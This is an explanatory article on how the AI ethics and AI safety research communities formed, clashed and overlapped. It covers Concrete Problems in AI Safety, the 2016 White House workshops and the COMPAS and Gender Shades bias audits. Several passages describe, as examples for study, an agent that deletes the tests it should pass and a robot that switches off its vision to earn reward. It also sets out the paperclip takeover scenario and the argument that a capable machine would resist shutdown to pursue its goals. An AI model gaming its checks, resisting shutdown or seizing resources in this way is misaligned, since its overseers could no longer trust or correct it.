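# AI ethics and AI safety: how two research communities formed, quarrelled and cooperated

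## What are AI ethics and AI safety?

AI ethics and AI safety are two fields of research and advocacy that try to keep artificial intelligence from doing harm. People in AI ethics work on the harm that AI systems do to people and groups, especially through bias, opacity, surveillance and concentrated power. People in AI safety work on keeping highly capable AI under control and on preventing a catastrophe from its failure or misuse. In November 2022 Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist spending a year at the AI company OpenAI, gave a talk to a student club in Texas, *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. He said that "AI safety", "AI ethics" and "AI alignment" all seem like synonyms to an outsider, but that he had had to learn at OpenAI that ethics and alignment are two communities that "despise each other". He compared them to the People's Front of Judea and the Judean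 People's Front, rival sects in a Monty Python film that share a cause but hate each other.

Usage varies, even within Aaronson's own writing on the subject. The pair he named was ethics and alignment, and three months later Aaronson (2023), in *Should GPT exist?*, used "AI safety" for the whole territory, with both camps inside it. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, retold the remark with "safety" in the place of "alignment", and the researchers who have since tried to measure the divide draw the line where he does. (Häggström is a mathematician who says that his own heart is mostly on the safety side, which is worth knowing when he judges between the two.)

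### What each field asks

Nearly all the systems in dispute are built with machine learning. Engineers give a program data instead of writing out the rules it should follow, and the program adjusts its own settings until its output fits the data.

Developers train a program to match faces to names by giving it photographs labelled with the right names, and the program adjusts itself until it seldom errs. If most of those photographs show people with light skin, the program can end up failing more often on people with darker skin. A good average score can hide this when the test photographs have the same make-up. A system is biased in this sense if it errs more often, or decides more harshly, for one group than for another. Engineers also use "bias" for a kind of adjustable number inside a model, but that sense is unrelated, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International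 AI Safety Report 2026*.

Researchers in AI ethics typically ask whom a system harms and who is accountable. Better photographs would settle only part of that, because someone chose the old photographs and someone sold the program, perhaps to a police force, and a person it wrongly matches may have no way to object. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe a field that traces such failures as much to the institutions around the machine as to the machine itself, because old inequalities get into the data and the program repeats them on a large scale. The field therefore favours remedies that are not purely technical, such as regulation or giving the people whom the system will affect a say in its design. Häggström's list of the field's topics is more mixed and includes deepfakes, intellectual property, privacy and the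 energy that AI consumes.

AI safety researchers typically ask whether a very capable system will do what its makers intend, and whether anyone can stop it if it does not. Much of their current work concerns language models, which are programs that have learned from an enormous body of text to predict the next word. Aaronson describes OpenAI's GPT-3 as a network of about 175 billion adjustable numbers, trained by predicting the next word trillions of times. This ability is useful because a likely continuation of a question is an answer. Developers can also connect a model to tools that let it run code or browse the web to complete a task, and the resulting system is usually called an agent.

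Suppose a company asks an agent to make a piece of software pass its tests, and the agent deletes the tests. The company wanted working software, and passing the tests was an adequate proxy for that until the agent found an easy way to satisfy it. Bengio and colleagues call this kind of fault goal misspecification. They distinguish it from goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that fits all its training data but carries it over wrongly to new situations.

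A deleted test is a nuisance. The worry in AI safety is what the same fault would do in a system far abler than people. In the stock story, which Aaronson told his audience, somebody puts a superintelligent AI in charge of a paperclip factory with orders to make as many as possible, and it turns the whole solar system into paperclips. Häggström grants that some readers will find this too cartoonish to take seriously, and sets out the argument underneath it:

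- It is possible to build a machine vastly better than any human at the kinds of thinking that taking over the world would require.
- Somebody could build it in the not-too-distant future.
- Unless its makers take care, it may develop goals very different from theirs, because high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal.

He adds that almost any goal is easier to reach for a machine that stays switched on and controls more resources, so it could come into conflict with people without being hostile to them. Häggström concedes that the claim about goals is not strictly proven, but thinks the support for it is too strong to ignore. Much of the quarrel between the fields starts with disagreement over this risk. In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) suggest that one of the root differences is how likely people think uncontrollable AI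 is. People in AI safety generally expect it to be possible if the technology keeps developing, while people in AI ethics think the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future, which gives them good reason to resent the time spent on it.

The paperclip machine lacks alignment, which Bengio and colleagues define as the propensity of an AI system to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. They add that the humans may be developers, users, a particular community or society as a whole. A face recogniser that tracks dissidents exactly as a government ordered is aligned with the government. Someone who asks only whether the system obeys its operators would have no complaint, but someone who asks whose purposes it serves would have a serious objection. Roytburg and Miller summarise the difference by saying that safety treats alignment as a problem of control and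 ethics treats it as a problem of justice. This summary is a bit too neat, since safety also covers deliberate misuse of powerful AI, but it explains how two people can use the same word and misunderstand each other.

### Existential risk, effective altruism and longtermism

Three other terms come up often in arguments about AI safety. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to do the most good per unit of money or effort, and it has been a large source of money and staff for AI safety. Longtermism, which grew out of that movement, is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time.

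Longtermists argue that if humanity survives, future people could vastly outnumber everyone now alive, so even a small improvement in the odds of survival would matter enormously. Effective altruists also ask whether anyone can make progress on a problem, however big it is, and Aaronson had long rated AI alignment poorly by that standard. He had known its leading advocates since about 2006 but kept his distance, because he saw neither experiments nor a rigorous mathematical theory that could show them when they were wrong. He changed his mind because of models such as GPT-3, which were too weak to threaten anyone but which researchers could use to test safety measures.

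People can worry about AI without being longtermists. Häggström has used the argument from future generations and still thinks it valid, but he has lost his enthusiasm for making it in public because he thinks a machine that might kill everyone alive today within years is reason enough for concern. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) call it an oversimplification to believe that people in AI safety are uniformly committed to strong longtermism, or that AI ethics researchers deny what AI can do.

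### Trouble with the labels

Some researchers would rather drop the labels. Bristow and colleagues argue that "ethics" misleads because effective altruism and longtermism are themselves positions in moral philosophy, so both sides are doing ethics. "Safety", if it refers only to human extinction, implies that a biased policing tool is not a safety matter for the people police use it on. "Alignment" can be a euphemism, since calling a program misaligned understates the harm when it wrongly deprives someone of a job. They also object to "near-term" and "long-term", the older names for the two sets of concerns, which Häggström wants to retire too. The choice of words is partly tactical. *AI Risks* (2023), an essay on the website of the security expert Bruce Schneier, treats vocabulary as part of the dispute and as a clue to speakers' motives.

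*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) classified researchers differently. It treated them all as one community, "AI Safety & Ethics", and asked 93 members for their main area of research. Of these, 32 chose technical work, 26 sociotechnical work (which studies a technology together with the people and institutions around it), 25 governance and 10 normative questions, meaning questions of value. This classification includes people who fit neither camp, such as specialists in governance. However, the survey does not show that the division between the camps has disappeared, because it recruited mainly at the conference of a professional body, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, where attendees are likely to be comfortable with both.

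How many people belong to both fields depends on how one counts. Roytburg and Miller collected 6,442 papers on either subject from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They counted the safety and ethics terms in each author's papers and scored the author by the share that were safety terms. Anyone who scored between all ethics and all safety counted as "mixed". Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 2,328 were mixed, or 51.0%. This test is generous, because an author with nine papers on deceptive AI and one that touches on fairness would count as mixed, and people who publish more are more likely to use a stray term from the other field. Among all 20,690 authors, most of whom had a single paper in the set, the share was 18.3%. So an interest in both subjects is fairly common among people who publish repeatedly, even though Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh find that 95.4% of papers do not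 engage with the other field.

Some researchers also work across both fields. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher who co-wrote the study with Gyevnár, was also in the writing group of the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence on advanced AI with an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The report's senior advisers include Stuart Russell, whose book *Human Compatible* is a standard work on the control of AI, and Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning. The report's scope, however, has moved away from AI ethics. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact, but Bengio and colleagues left these out of the 2026 edition to concentrate on risks that arise at the frontier of what AI can do.

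Aaronson does not fit neatly into either camp. He called himself an adherent of a "reform" version of AI alignment and wanted a single scientific field to cover all concerns about AI, from present systems to speculative future ones.

The labels therefore describe tendencies, and a claim about "the ethics side" or "the safety side" needs to be supported by a named person or a count. In the same lecture, Aaronson said that people in AI ethics are almost all on the political left and that people in alignment are often centrists or libertarians. He may well be right, but he was five months into the subject and gave no figures. Häggström also sees a leaning towards social-justice politics among many AI ethicists, but presumes that there are AI ethicists on all sides of the political spectrum. Both accounts are impressions, and neither is evidence of what any particular researcher thinks.

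### The accelerationists

A third group, the accelerationists, opposes the demands of both fields and wants AI developed faster. Their best-known text is a manifesto that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published in October 2023. The Conversation's *A new Silicon Valley manifesto reveals the bleak, dangerous philosophy* (2023) noted that he describes himself as an "accelerationist". Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) reprinted his list of enemies, by which he meant bad ideas rather than bad people. The list includes "existential risk", "tech ethics", sustainability and risk management. He argues that AI could end many common causes of death, from car crashes to pandemics, so delaying it will lead to deaths. He therefore considers impeding its development "a form of murder", a phrase quoted in 404 Media's *Marc Andreesen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is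 a Form of Murder*.

Häggström also puts the economist Tyler Cowen and the AI researcher Yann LeCun in this camp, whose members he says share a fear that excessive caution and regulation will slow or halt the progress on which human flourishing depends. He has found people proposing every possible alliance of two of the three camps against the third. At a public debate in June 2023 on whether AI poses an existential risk, LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, whom Häggström classes as an AI ethicist, argued the sceptical side against Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark. Émile Torres, a critic of AI safety, groups the safety community with the accelerationists because of their common intellectual roots. Häggström regards ethics and safety as natural allies, since both call for caution and the accelerationists play down the dangers that worry either of them. Aaronson had seen signs of that alliance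 in February 2023 and did not welcome it. He wrote that the two camps agreed on almost nothing, yet both seemed to be concluding that generative AI should be shut down, which left moderates like him to argue against it.

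## How did two separate research communities form between 2014 and 2019?

Bo and colleagues write that the roots of AI ethics and AI safety include technology ethics, the social study of technology and safety engineering. They date the formal start of both fields to the mid-2010s, when organisations were beginning to adopt AI systems.

Until then, concern about runaway machines had been mostly marginal. I. J. Good, one of the early AI researchers, wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) describes how the early predictions of human-level AI then failed, most researchers moved to narrow programs for particular tasks, and many avoided the subject of human-level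 AI because it might damage their reputations. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky founded a small institute to speed up the development of AI, but he then began to fear the technology. By 2005 the institute was working on the risks, which most scientists in the field ignored. It renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.

### 2014 and 2015

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who led the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, published *Superintelligence* in 2014. Baum attributes the sudden interest in long-term AI mainly to this book, whose sober tone made the subject look serious, and to public comments by celebrities. It also helped that deep learning (machine learning with many-layered networks) was producing results that made bold projections seem less fanciful. Donations to MIRI and similar organisations grew in 2014 and 2015. In 2015 many AI researchers signed an open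 letter on how to gain the benefits of AI while avoiding its pitfalls, and Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark published a list of research priorities. Many of their colleagues were unconvinced. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, compared worrying about future AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

The first regular meeting on AI ethics grew out of a government review of "big data". President Obama ordered the 90-day review at the start of 2014. The reviewers concluded that automated decisions could discriminate even when nobody meant them to, and asked for more technical expertise to stop it. In response, Hardt and Barocas organized a one-day workshop on 12 December at NIPS (now NeurIPS), a large machine learning conference, in Montreal. They called it *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, soon shortened to FAT/ML. The announcement listed questions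 that engineers could work on: how to define fairness formally, how to remove discriminatory bias without losing accuracy, and how to test whether an existing program complies with a policy.

One of the closing panellists described the day in a post on the blog mathbabe, *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014). The blogger had left a job in 2011 to study these questions and had known of nobody else doing so, but this event filled a room with people from law, computer science and policy.

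Michael Tschantz presented an experiment on Google's advertising that he had run with Anupam Datta. They set up clean browsers as invented users who were identical except that some were "men" and others "women". The men saw far more advertisements for a career coaching service that promoted jobs paying over $200,000. The advertisers may have expected men to pay more for coaching, and the experiment could not show whether Google or the advertisers were responsible for the difference. Sorelle Friedler spoke about a program that sorts job applications. Removing race from the data does not make such a program fair, because a postcode can stand in for race, so she and her colleagues had devised a precise test of whether the remaining data still reveals it. They also proposed ranking applicants within their own group and choosing from the top of each, which the blogger mathbabe recognised as affirmative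 action and approved of.

Two other talks were about government. Ed Felten and Josh Kroll proposed an encrypted record that would prove an agency had applied the same procedure to everyone, though it would not prove that the procedure was just. David Robinson and Harlan Yu described their work in Washington with civil rights groups and policymakers. So AI ethics researchers had political contacts from the field's first workshop, and within two years Felten was helping to run the White House's work on AI.

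### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

AI safety had a famous book and several non-profits by 2016, but not much that an ordinary machine learning engineer could test. In June of that year Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, set out to change that. Three of the six authors worked at Google Brain, one at OpenAI (then a non-profit), one at Stanford and one at Berkeley. They wrote about accidents, by which they meant unintended and harmful behaviour that arises from poor design. Their running example was a robot that cleans an office, and it illustrated five problems:

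- **Negative side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room, and nobody told it that vases matter.
- **Reward hacking.** A robot that earns its reward when it sees no mess switches off its own vision, or covers the mess up. The agent that deletes the tests it should pass has the same fault.
- **Scalable oversight.** The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but its owners cannot answer a question about every object it finds. It has to learn the right behaviour from infrequent checks.
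- **Safe exploration.** The robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but must never try a wet mop on an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift.** Habits that the robot learned in one setting do harm in another. It might meet an office pet for the first time and wash it with soap.

The first two problems arise when the designer specifies the wrong objective. Scalable oversight is a problem when the designer knows the right objective but checking it often is impractical. The last two can occur even with a correct objective, because the system has learned too little or from the wrong data.

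Side effects are hard to engineer away because a designer can forbid the robot to break vases but cannot list everything else it should leave alone. If the robot lost more reward the further the office moved from its original state, it would resist all changes, including those made by people. The penalty could instead compare the office with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. The robot would then have no reason to resist other people's changes, but "nothing" is hard to define, since suddenly going limp while carrying a heavy box would itself have an effect. The paper offers several more proposals but no solution.

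Amodei and colleagues were polite about both neighbouring groups but set their own work apart from them. They described Bostrom's institute and MIRI as part of a "futurist community" whose work was more philosophical and had little to do with modern machine learning. They argued that one could discuss accidents without invoking superintelligence, and that invoking it could lead to needless speculation. They strongly supported AI ethics work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, but said their own subject was a different class of problem. Near the end they briefly asked how engineers can make sure that machine learning systems do not discriminate, and how they can protect privacy when the data are sensitive, as medical records are. They called such research urgent and expected "fruitful intersection" with their own.

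The two fields overlapped more than that brief mention suggests. A face recogniser trained mostly on light-skinned people, for instance, suffers from distributional shift, the paper's fifth problem. Amodei and colleagues warned that such systems can be confidently wrong, and that their errors can be offensive as well as dangerous. An engineer could have treated this problem as a question of fairness without changing the mathematics, though the paper did not address accountability.

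### The White House workshops of 2016

The American government took up AI ethics and AI safety in separate workshops in the summer of 2016. Inside Privacy's *White House Announces Artificial Intelligence Workshops and Working Group* (2016) lists workshops on law and governance in Seattle on 24 May, AI for social good in Washington on 7 June, and safety and control in Pittsburgh on 28 June. A fourth, on social and economic implications, followed in New York on 7 July.

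The Pittsburgh and New York meetings were very different. Byron Spice, announcing the Pittsburgh workshop for its co-host Carnegie Mellon University, said 17 technical experts would discuss how to keep AI systems safe and under control. In New York, according to the AI Now Institute, 100 experts spent a day privately discussing inequality, labour, ethics and healthcare, then joined a free public event in the evening. Kate Crawford of Microsoft and Meredith Whittaker of Google chaired the New York meeting. NYU Law's *NYU’s Information Law Institute and White House jointly present symposium* says they wanted to discuss decisions that society would face in the next five to ten years. GeekWire reported that New York deputy mayor Alicia Glen warned there that AI can discriminate whether or not anyone intends it to.

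The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which reported on the workshops, reunited the two subjects in a single chapter, "Fairness, Safety, and Governance". It described the two challenges as technically related, since engineers in both cases try to prevent unintended behaviour and to produce evidence that failures are unlikely. One of its examples was a photo-captioning program that was accurate on most pictures but had labelled some dark-skinned faces "gorilla". The report said that more extensive testing could have caught the error, and drew on an argument for such testing that the computer scientist Andrew Moore had made at the safety workshop.

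Yet the same chapter shows how far apart the audiences were. Justice and fairness were a common theme at three of the workshops, but not at the one in Pittsburgh, where the first author of *Concrete Problems* spoke. The Council reprinted the paper's list of cleaning-robot problems under "Safety and Control". It associated fairness with decisions about people, such as bail and hiring, and safety with physical equipment that has to cope with surprises outside the laboratory. On that definition, safety mostly concerned people who build cars and drones.

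Elsewhere in the report, the National Science and Technology Council concluded that concerns about superintelligence should have "little impact on current policy". It reasoned that the right policies for the near-to-medium term were almost the same whether or not those concerns were justified: deal with present risks to security, privacy and safety, and fund some research on longer-term capabilities. This argument depended on the Council's expectation that general AI was at least decades away, and someone who expected it sooner would have had less reason to agree.

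MIRI still called the outcome very promising in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), because the government had acknowledged the long-term discussion at all. It also published a selection of the outside comments sent to the White House. The Future of Humanity Institute recommended four research topics, two of which, scalable oversight and reward hacking, also appeared in *Concrete Problems*, so the philosophers and the engineers were beginning to share a vocabulary. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional society, said that most AI researchers were sceptical of Bostrom's superintelligence, but it supported safety research framed as engineering and asked the government to fund a new discipline of "AI Safety Engineering".

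### From workshops to institutions

Crawford and Whittaker turned their symposium into a permanent body, the AI Now Institute at New York University. Its *AI Now 2018 Report* (2018) describes the institute as the first university research centre devoted to the social significance of AI, and as one of the few AI institutes led by women. Researchers in this part of AI ethics also studied who was doing AI research. The White House report had found that women made up only 13.7% of the participants at NIPS in 2015, and many of the people who sent in comments had argued that an AI workforce drawn from a narrow group was more likely to build biased systems.

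The institute's agenda also became more political. Healthcare was one of its four themes in 2016 but was not a main heading a year later. Campolo, Sanfilippo and colleagues (2017) organised their findings in *Automation & AI have potential to both increase productivity* under labour and automation, bias and inclusion, rights and liberties, and ethics and governance.

FAT/ML meanwhile grew from a side event into a standalone conference. Its successor, FAT*, met in New York for two days in February 2018. Benthall explains in _Critical reflections on FAT* 2018_ that the asterisk is a programmer's wildcard. It signalled a wider scope than that of the earlier workshops, which had covered machine learning, recommender systems and language processing separately. PMLR's *Proceedings of the 1st Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency* reflects this scope, with mathematical papers on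 the trade-offs in making a classifier fair, a study of gender stereotypes in Bollywood films, and Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's audit of commercial face analysis. The conference is now called FAccT and belongs to the Association for Computing Machinery, a society for computing professionals.

The science of fairness in machine learning was less settled than the field's institutions. In March 2018, Alexandra Chouldechova and Aaron Roth gathered a group of experts to take stock of the research. In *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018), they reported an "explosion" of interest over the previous few years but judged the fundamental science still "nascent".

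### Why they stayed apart

The two communities formed partly because their members came to AI from different directions. According to Baum, people concerned with the long term usually began by worrying about the future of humanity and became interested in AI because it might decide that future. They compared AI with nuclear war and climate change, and problems on the scale of a biased bail program hardly entered that comparison. Those concerned with the present, whom Baum calls "presentists", began with existing AI systems and asked how these were affecting society. This difference explains why two people could both call themselves worried about AI and have read almost none of the same books. Baum is generalising from his reading and his dealings with both groups, however, and his "presentists" include sceptics such as Ng who had no particular interest in discrimination.

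The two communities attracted people with different training. Baum notes that the long-term side drew an unusual number of philosophers and cosmologists. FAT/ML attracted lawyers and policy specialists as well as computer scientists, and the wider field of AI ethics also included interviews and research done with the people a system affects. Bo and colleagues find that this tradition developed largely in parallel to AI safety. There was also a gap within AI safety. In his comment to the White House, Andrew Critch of MIRI complained that machine learning researchers tended to build something and see what happened, which he thought would be a reckless way to approach a superintelligent machine.

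Each field also had its own places to publish. AI ethics developed within an existing academic conference, and its researchers then founded their own, with reviewers and published proceedings, so a young lawyer or computer scientist could build a career on papers about fairness. Much of the early thinking on AI safety circulated in a book, reports from small non-profits and informal online posts. *Concrete Problems* came out as a preprint, a paper released without waiting for a journal or conference, and two of its authors credited their own earlier postings as an inspiration for parts of it. Publishing this way was quick and open to outsiders, but researchers who kept up with the field through conference proceedings could easily miss the work.

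The separation was never complete. In 2015 and 2016, at least, "ethics" could still cover the control of superintelligent machines. MIRI researchers presented a paper on "corrigibility", the problem of building an AI that lets people correct it or switch it off, at a 2015 AAAI workshop on AI and ethics. The next year, another AAAI workshop, "AI, Ethics, and Society", included a paper by MIRI's Jessica Taylor on safer ways for a machine to pursue its goals. AAAI now has a conference of the same name, AIES, which Bo and colleagues list with FAccT as an AI ethics venue.

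## What did the landmark audits of algorithmic bias find?

The public learned about AI ethics largely through algorithmic audits, which are structured tests, often by outsiders, of what errors or harms a system causes and who they affect. Four studies from 2016 to 2019 became the standard examples. They examined a risk score that judges see, software that guesses a person's sex from their face, and a program that selects patients for extra care.

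### COMPAS

COMPAS is a program that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. The company Northpointe sold it to courts and jails, which used its scores in decisions about release before trial and, increasingly, sentencing. In 2016 ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, compared the scores with what defendants later did.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that the reporters chose Broward County, Florida, because it was large, used COMPAS before trial, and was subject to a strong state public records law. They obtained the scores of all 18,610 people the county assessed in 2013 and 2014, kept the 11,757 who were awaiting trial, and matched them to court and jail records by name and date of birth. A defendant counted as a reoffender if a new offence led to a jail booking within two years. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica treated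 any score above 4, which Northpointe labels "medium" or "high", as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

Northpointe did not publish its calculation. ProPublica reported that the scores came from 137 questions, which defendants answered or staff filled in from criminal records. The company disclosed that education and employment were among the factors but kept the details secret. The reporters could therefore check only whether the predictions came true. They had two years of records for 7,214 people, including 6,150 who were Black or white:

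| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, rated low | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, rated medium or high | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, rated low | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, rated medium or high | 1,369 | 505 |

ProPublica found that COMPAS's mistakes tended to count against Black defendants and in favour of white ones. The false positive rate, the share of people who did not reoffend but were rated higher risk, was 45% for Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23% for white defendants (349 of 1,488). The false negative rate, the share of people who did reoffend but were rated low risk, was 28% for Black defendants and 48% for white defendants.

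Northpointe looked at the defendants whom COMPAS had rated medium or high risk. Of these, 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants reoffended, so such a rating meant about the same thing for both groups. By this measure the program looks fair, and if anything slightly lenient towards Black defendants. ProPublica replied that this was the point of view of Northpointe's customers, mainly judges, and that things looked very different to a defendant wrongly classed as a future criminal.

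Nobody disputed the arithmetic. Both sides were using the same eight numbers and dividing them differently.

(The program was also not very accurate for anyone. Given two defendants, one of whom reoffended, it gave that one the higher risk category about 64% of the time, where a coin would manage 50%. Northpointe's own rule of thumb put satisfactory accuracy at 70%.)

### Why both sides were right

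It is natural to think that a better program could have satisfied both ProPublica and Northpointe. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that it could not, as long as the two groups reoffend at different rates. Her proof relates four quantities, each measured separately for each group:

- ***p*, the base rate:** the share of the group who reoffend.
- **PPV, the positive predictive value:** of the people whom the program rates as risks, the share who do reoffend. Northpointe wanted this to be equal.
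- **FPR, the false positive rate:** of the people who do not reoffend, the share whom the program wrongly rates as risks.
- **FNR, the false negative rate:** of the people who do reoffend, the share whom the program wrongly rates as low risk. ProPublica wanted this and the FPR to be equal.

The four always satisfy this equation:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

It follows from counting. The program correctly flags a fraction *p* × (1 − FNR) of the group. For every person it flags correctly, it flags (1 − PPV)/PPV people wrongly. Multiplying these two numbers gives the wrongly flagged fraction of the whole group. Dividing that by 1 − *p*, the fraction who do not reoffend, gives the false positive rate.

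Suppose that the PPV is 0.6 and the FNR is 0.4 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, 500 people reoffend. The program correctly flags 300 of them, and since 60% of its flags are correct, it must also wrongly flag 200 of the 500 people who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 40%. In the second group, 300 people reoffend. The program correctly flags 180 of them and wrongly flags 120 of the 700 people who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of about 17%.

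The gap comes entirely from the base rates, and race is not an input to the calculation. An engineer could lower the first group's false positive rate to 17% by flagging fewer of its members, but with the PPV kept at 0.6, the program would then miss 74% of that group's reoffenders, compared with 40% in the other group. In the Broward County data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Chouldechova concludes that the imbalance in COMPAS was not a coincidence and that Northpointe could not have removed it while keeping the predictive values equal. The imbalance also persists at a cutoff score of 7, which is higher than the cutoff ProPublica used and some critics thought too low.

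The result also holds for programs that give each person a probability instead of labelling them "risk" or "low risk". In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) set three conditions for such programs. The first was calibration, which means that of the people in either group who score 30%, about 30% go on to reoffend. The other two were that reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and that non-reoffenders do too. The paper proves that a program can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates, and that a program that nearly meets them must be close to one of those cases. The theorem covers any method of assigning scores, including a judge's instinctive estimates.

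So someone has to choose which kind of unfairness to accept, and Kleinberg and colleagues expressly declined to recommend one. Chouldechova also calls fairness a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one, but she shows how the choice affects people who are punished more harshly because of a high score. If a court added 12 months to the sentence of every defendant whom COMPAS rated as a risk, ProPublica's error rates imply that Black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve about two and a half months more, on average, than white defendants who would not have reoffended. If a high score brought help instead, as some risk scores are meant to, the same error rates would give more of that help to Black people who did not need it, so the same program can be objectionable in one use and harmless in another.

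I think there is a further problem, though it has less to do with the mathematics.

ProPublica's data record arrests and charges, not crimes. If the police are more likely to arrest Black people for the same conduct, part of the gap between 51% and 39% reflects policing, and a score can pass Northpointe's test by accurately predicting those arrests. ProPublica cited a Canadian research team that had raised this possibility about another risk score. Court records cannot settle the question because they contain only the offences the police knew about.

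The data also contained a clear mistake. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had kept too many reoffenders in its two-year dataset, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. This distorts the predictive values, which depend on how common reoffending is. It has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, because the first is calculated only from people who did not reoffend and the second only from people who did. ProPublica's main finding therefore still held after the correction.

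### *Gender Shades*

The next landmark audit, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), tested commercial software that classifies faces as male or female. It involved less argument over definitions, because labelling a woman as a man is a mistake by any measure. Joy Buolamwini was at the MIT Media Lab and Timnit Gebru at Microsoft Research, and one of the products they tested was Microsoft's.

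Buolamwini and Gebru first looked at the photographs that researchers used to test facial analysis software. In two well-known collections, 79.6% and 86.2% of the people had lighter skin, so a high average accuracy could hide failures on darker faces. They therefore made their own collection, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries because many of their parliamentarians were women and because their populations were at opposite ends of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point medical scale, and the researchers called the lower three types "lighter" and the upper three "darker". Of the people in the new collection, 46.4% had darker skin and 44.6% were female.

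In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese company's service. These were the error rates:

| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

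A customer who saw only the bottom row might have thought any of these products good enough to use. Darker-skinned women made up about a fifth of the portraits but well over half of each product's errors. Reporting results separately by skin type and by sex would not have been enough either. Face++ did worst on darker-skinned women, but it was slightly better on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men, so it did not fail on dark skin in general. Breaking results down by combinations of traits is called intersectional analysis.

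Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether worse photographs from some African parliaments could explain the results by looking at South Africa alone, whose portraits were consistent in quality and included people with a wide range of skin types. The pattern remained, and all of Microsoft's mistakes there were on women with darker skin. They were less certain of the cause, because darker skin might go together with face shapes or ways of presenting as a woman that were rare in the companies' training data, and none of the companies had said what that data was.

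The audit included only about 270 darker-skinned women and tested only one task, with two possible answers. Its portraits were well lit and posed, so the researchers expected higher error rates on everyday photographs.

### The follow-up, and Amazon's reply

Each company had received the results in December 2017, about two months before publication, with the other companies' names removed. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 to find out whether the publicity had made a difference. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the original audit, and their error rates on darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The gap in error rates between Microsoft's best-served and worst-served groups had shrunk from 20.8 points to 1.5. IBM's had halved but was still almost 17 points. The companies had no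 access to the portraits, so they could not have trained their software on them.

Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and a smaller company, Kairos, which the first audit had left out. Amazon's product misclassified 31.37% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's misclassified 22.50%, error rates similar to those of the named companies a year earlier. This suggests that naming companies gets them to improve their products, especially when competitors can see each other's results. However, this was not a controlled experiment. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos on these portraits in 2017, so their products might have been improving too.

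The day after the results appeared, Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, called the research misleading in *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. His main complaint was that it tested facial analysis, which guesses attributes such as sex or whether someone is smiling. Police use facial recognition, which compares faces to find a match, and Wood said the two rely on different technology and data. He added that the researchers had tested an outdated version and had not said what confidence level they required before accepting an answer. Amazon advised police to use only matches with a confidence of at least 99%. Its own test of gender classification on more than 12,000 images had found no significant difference in accuracy between six ethnic groups.

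Wood was right about the difference between the two technologies, but Raji and Buolamwini had tested a gender classifier that Amazon was selling, and its errors were real regardless of what the company's other product could do. Amazon's own test is hard to evaluate because the post gave no error rates and did not say whether women in each ethnic group had fared worse than men, which was the comparison at issue. The 99% threshold was advice to customers, so it protected a suspect only if the police followed it.

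### Testing face recognition itself

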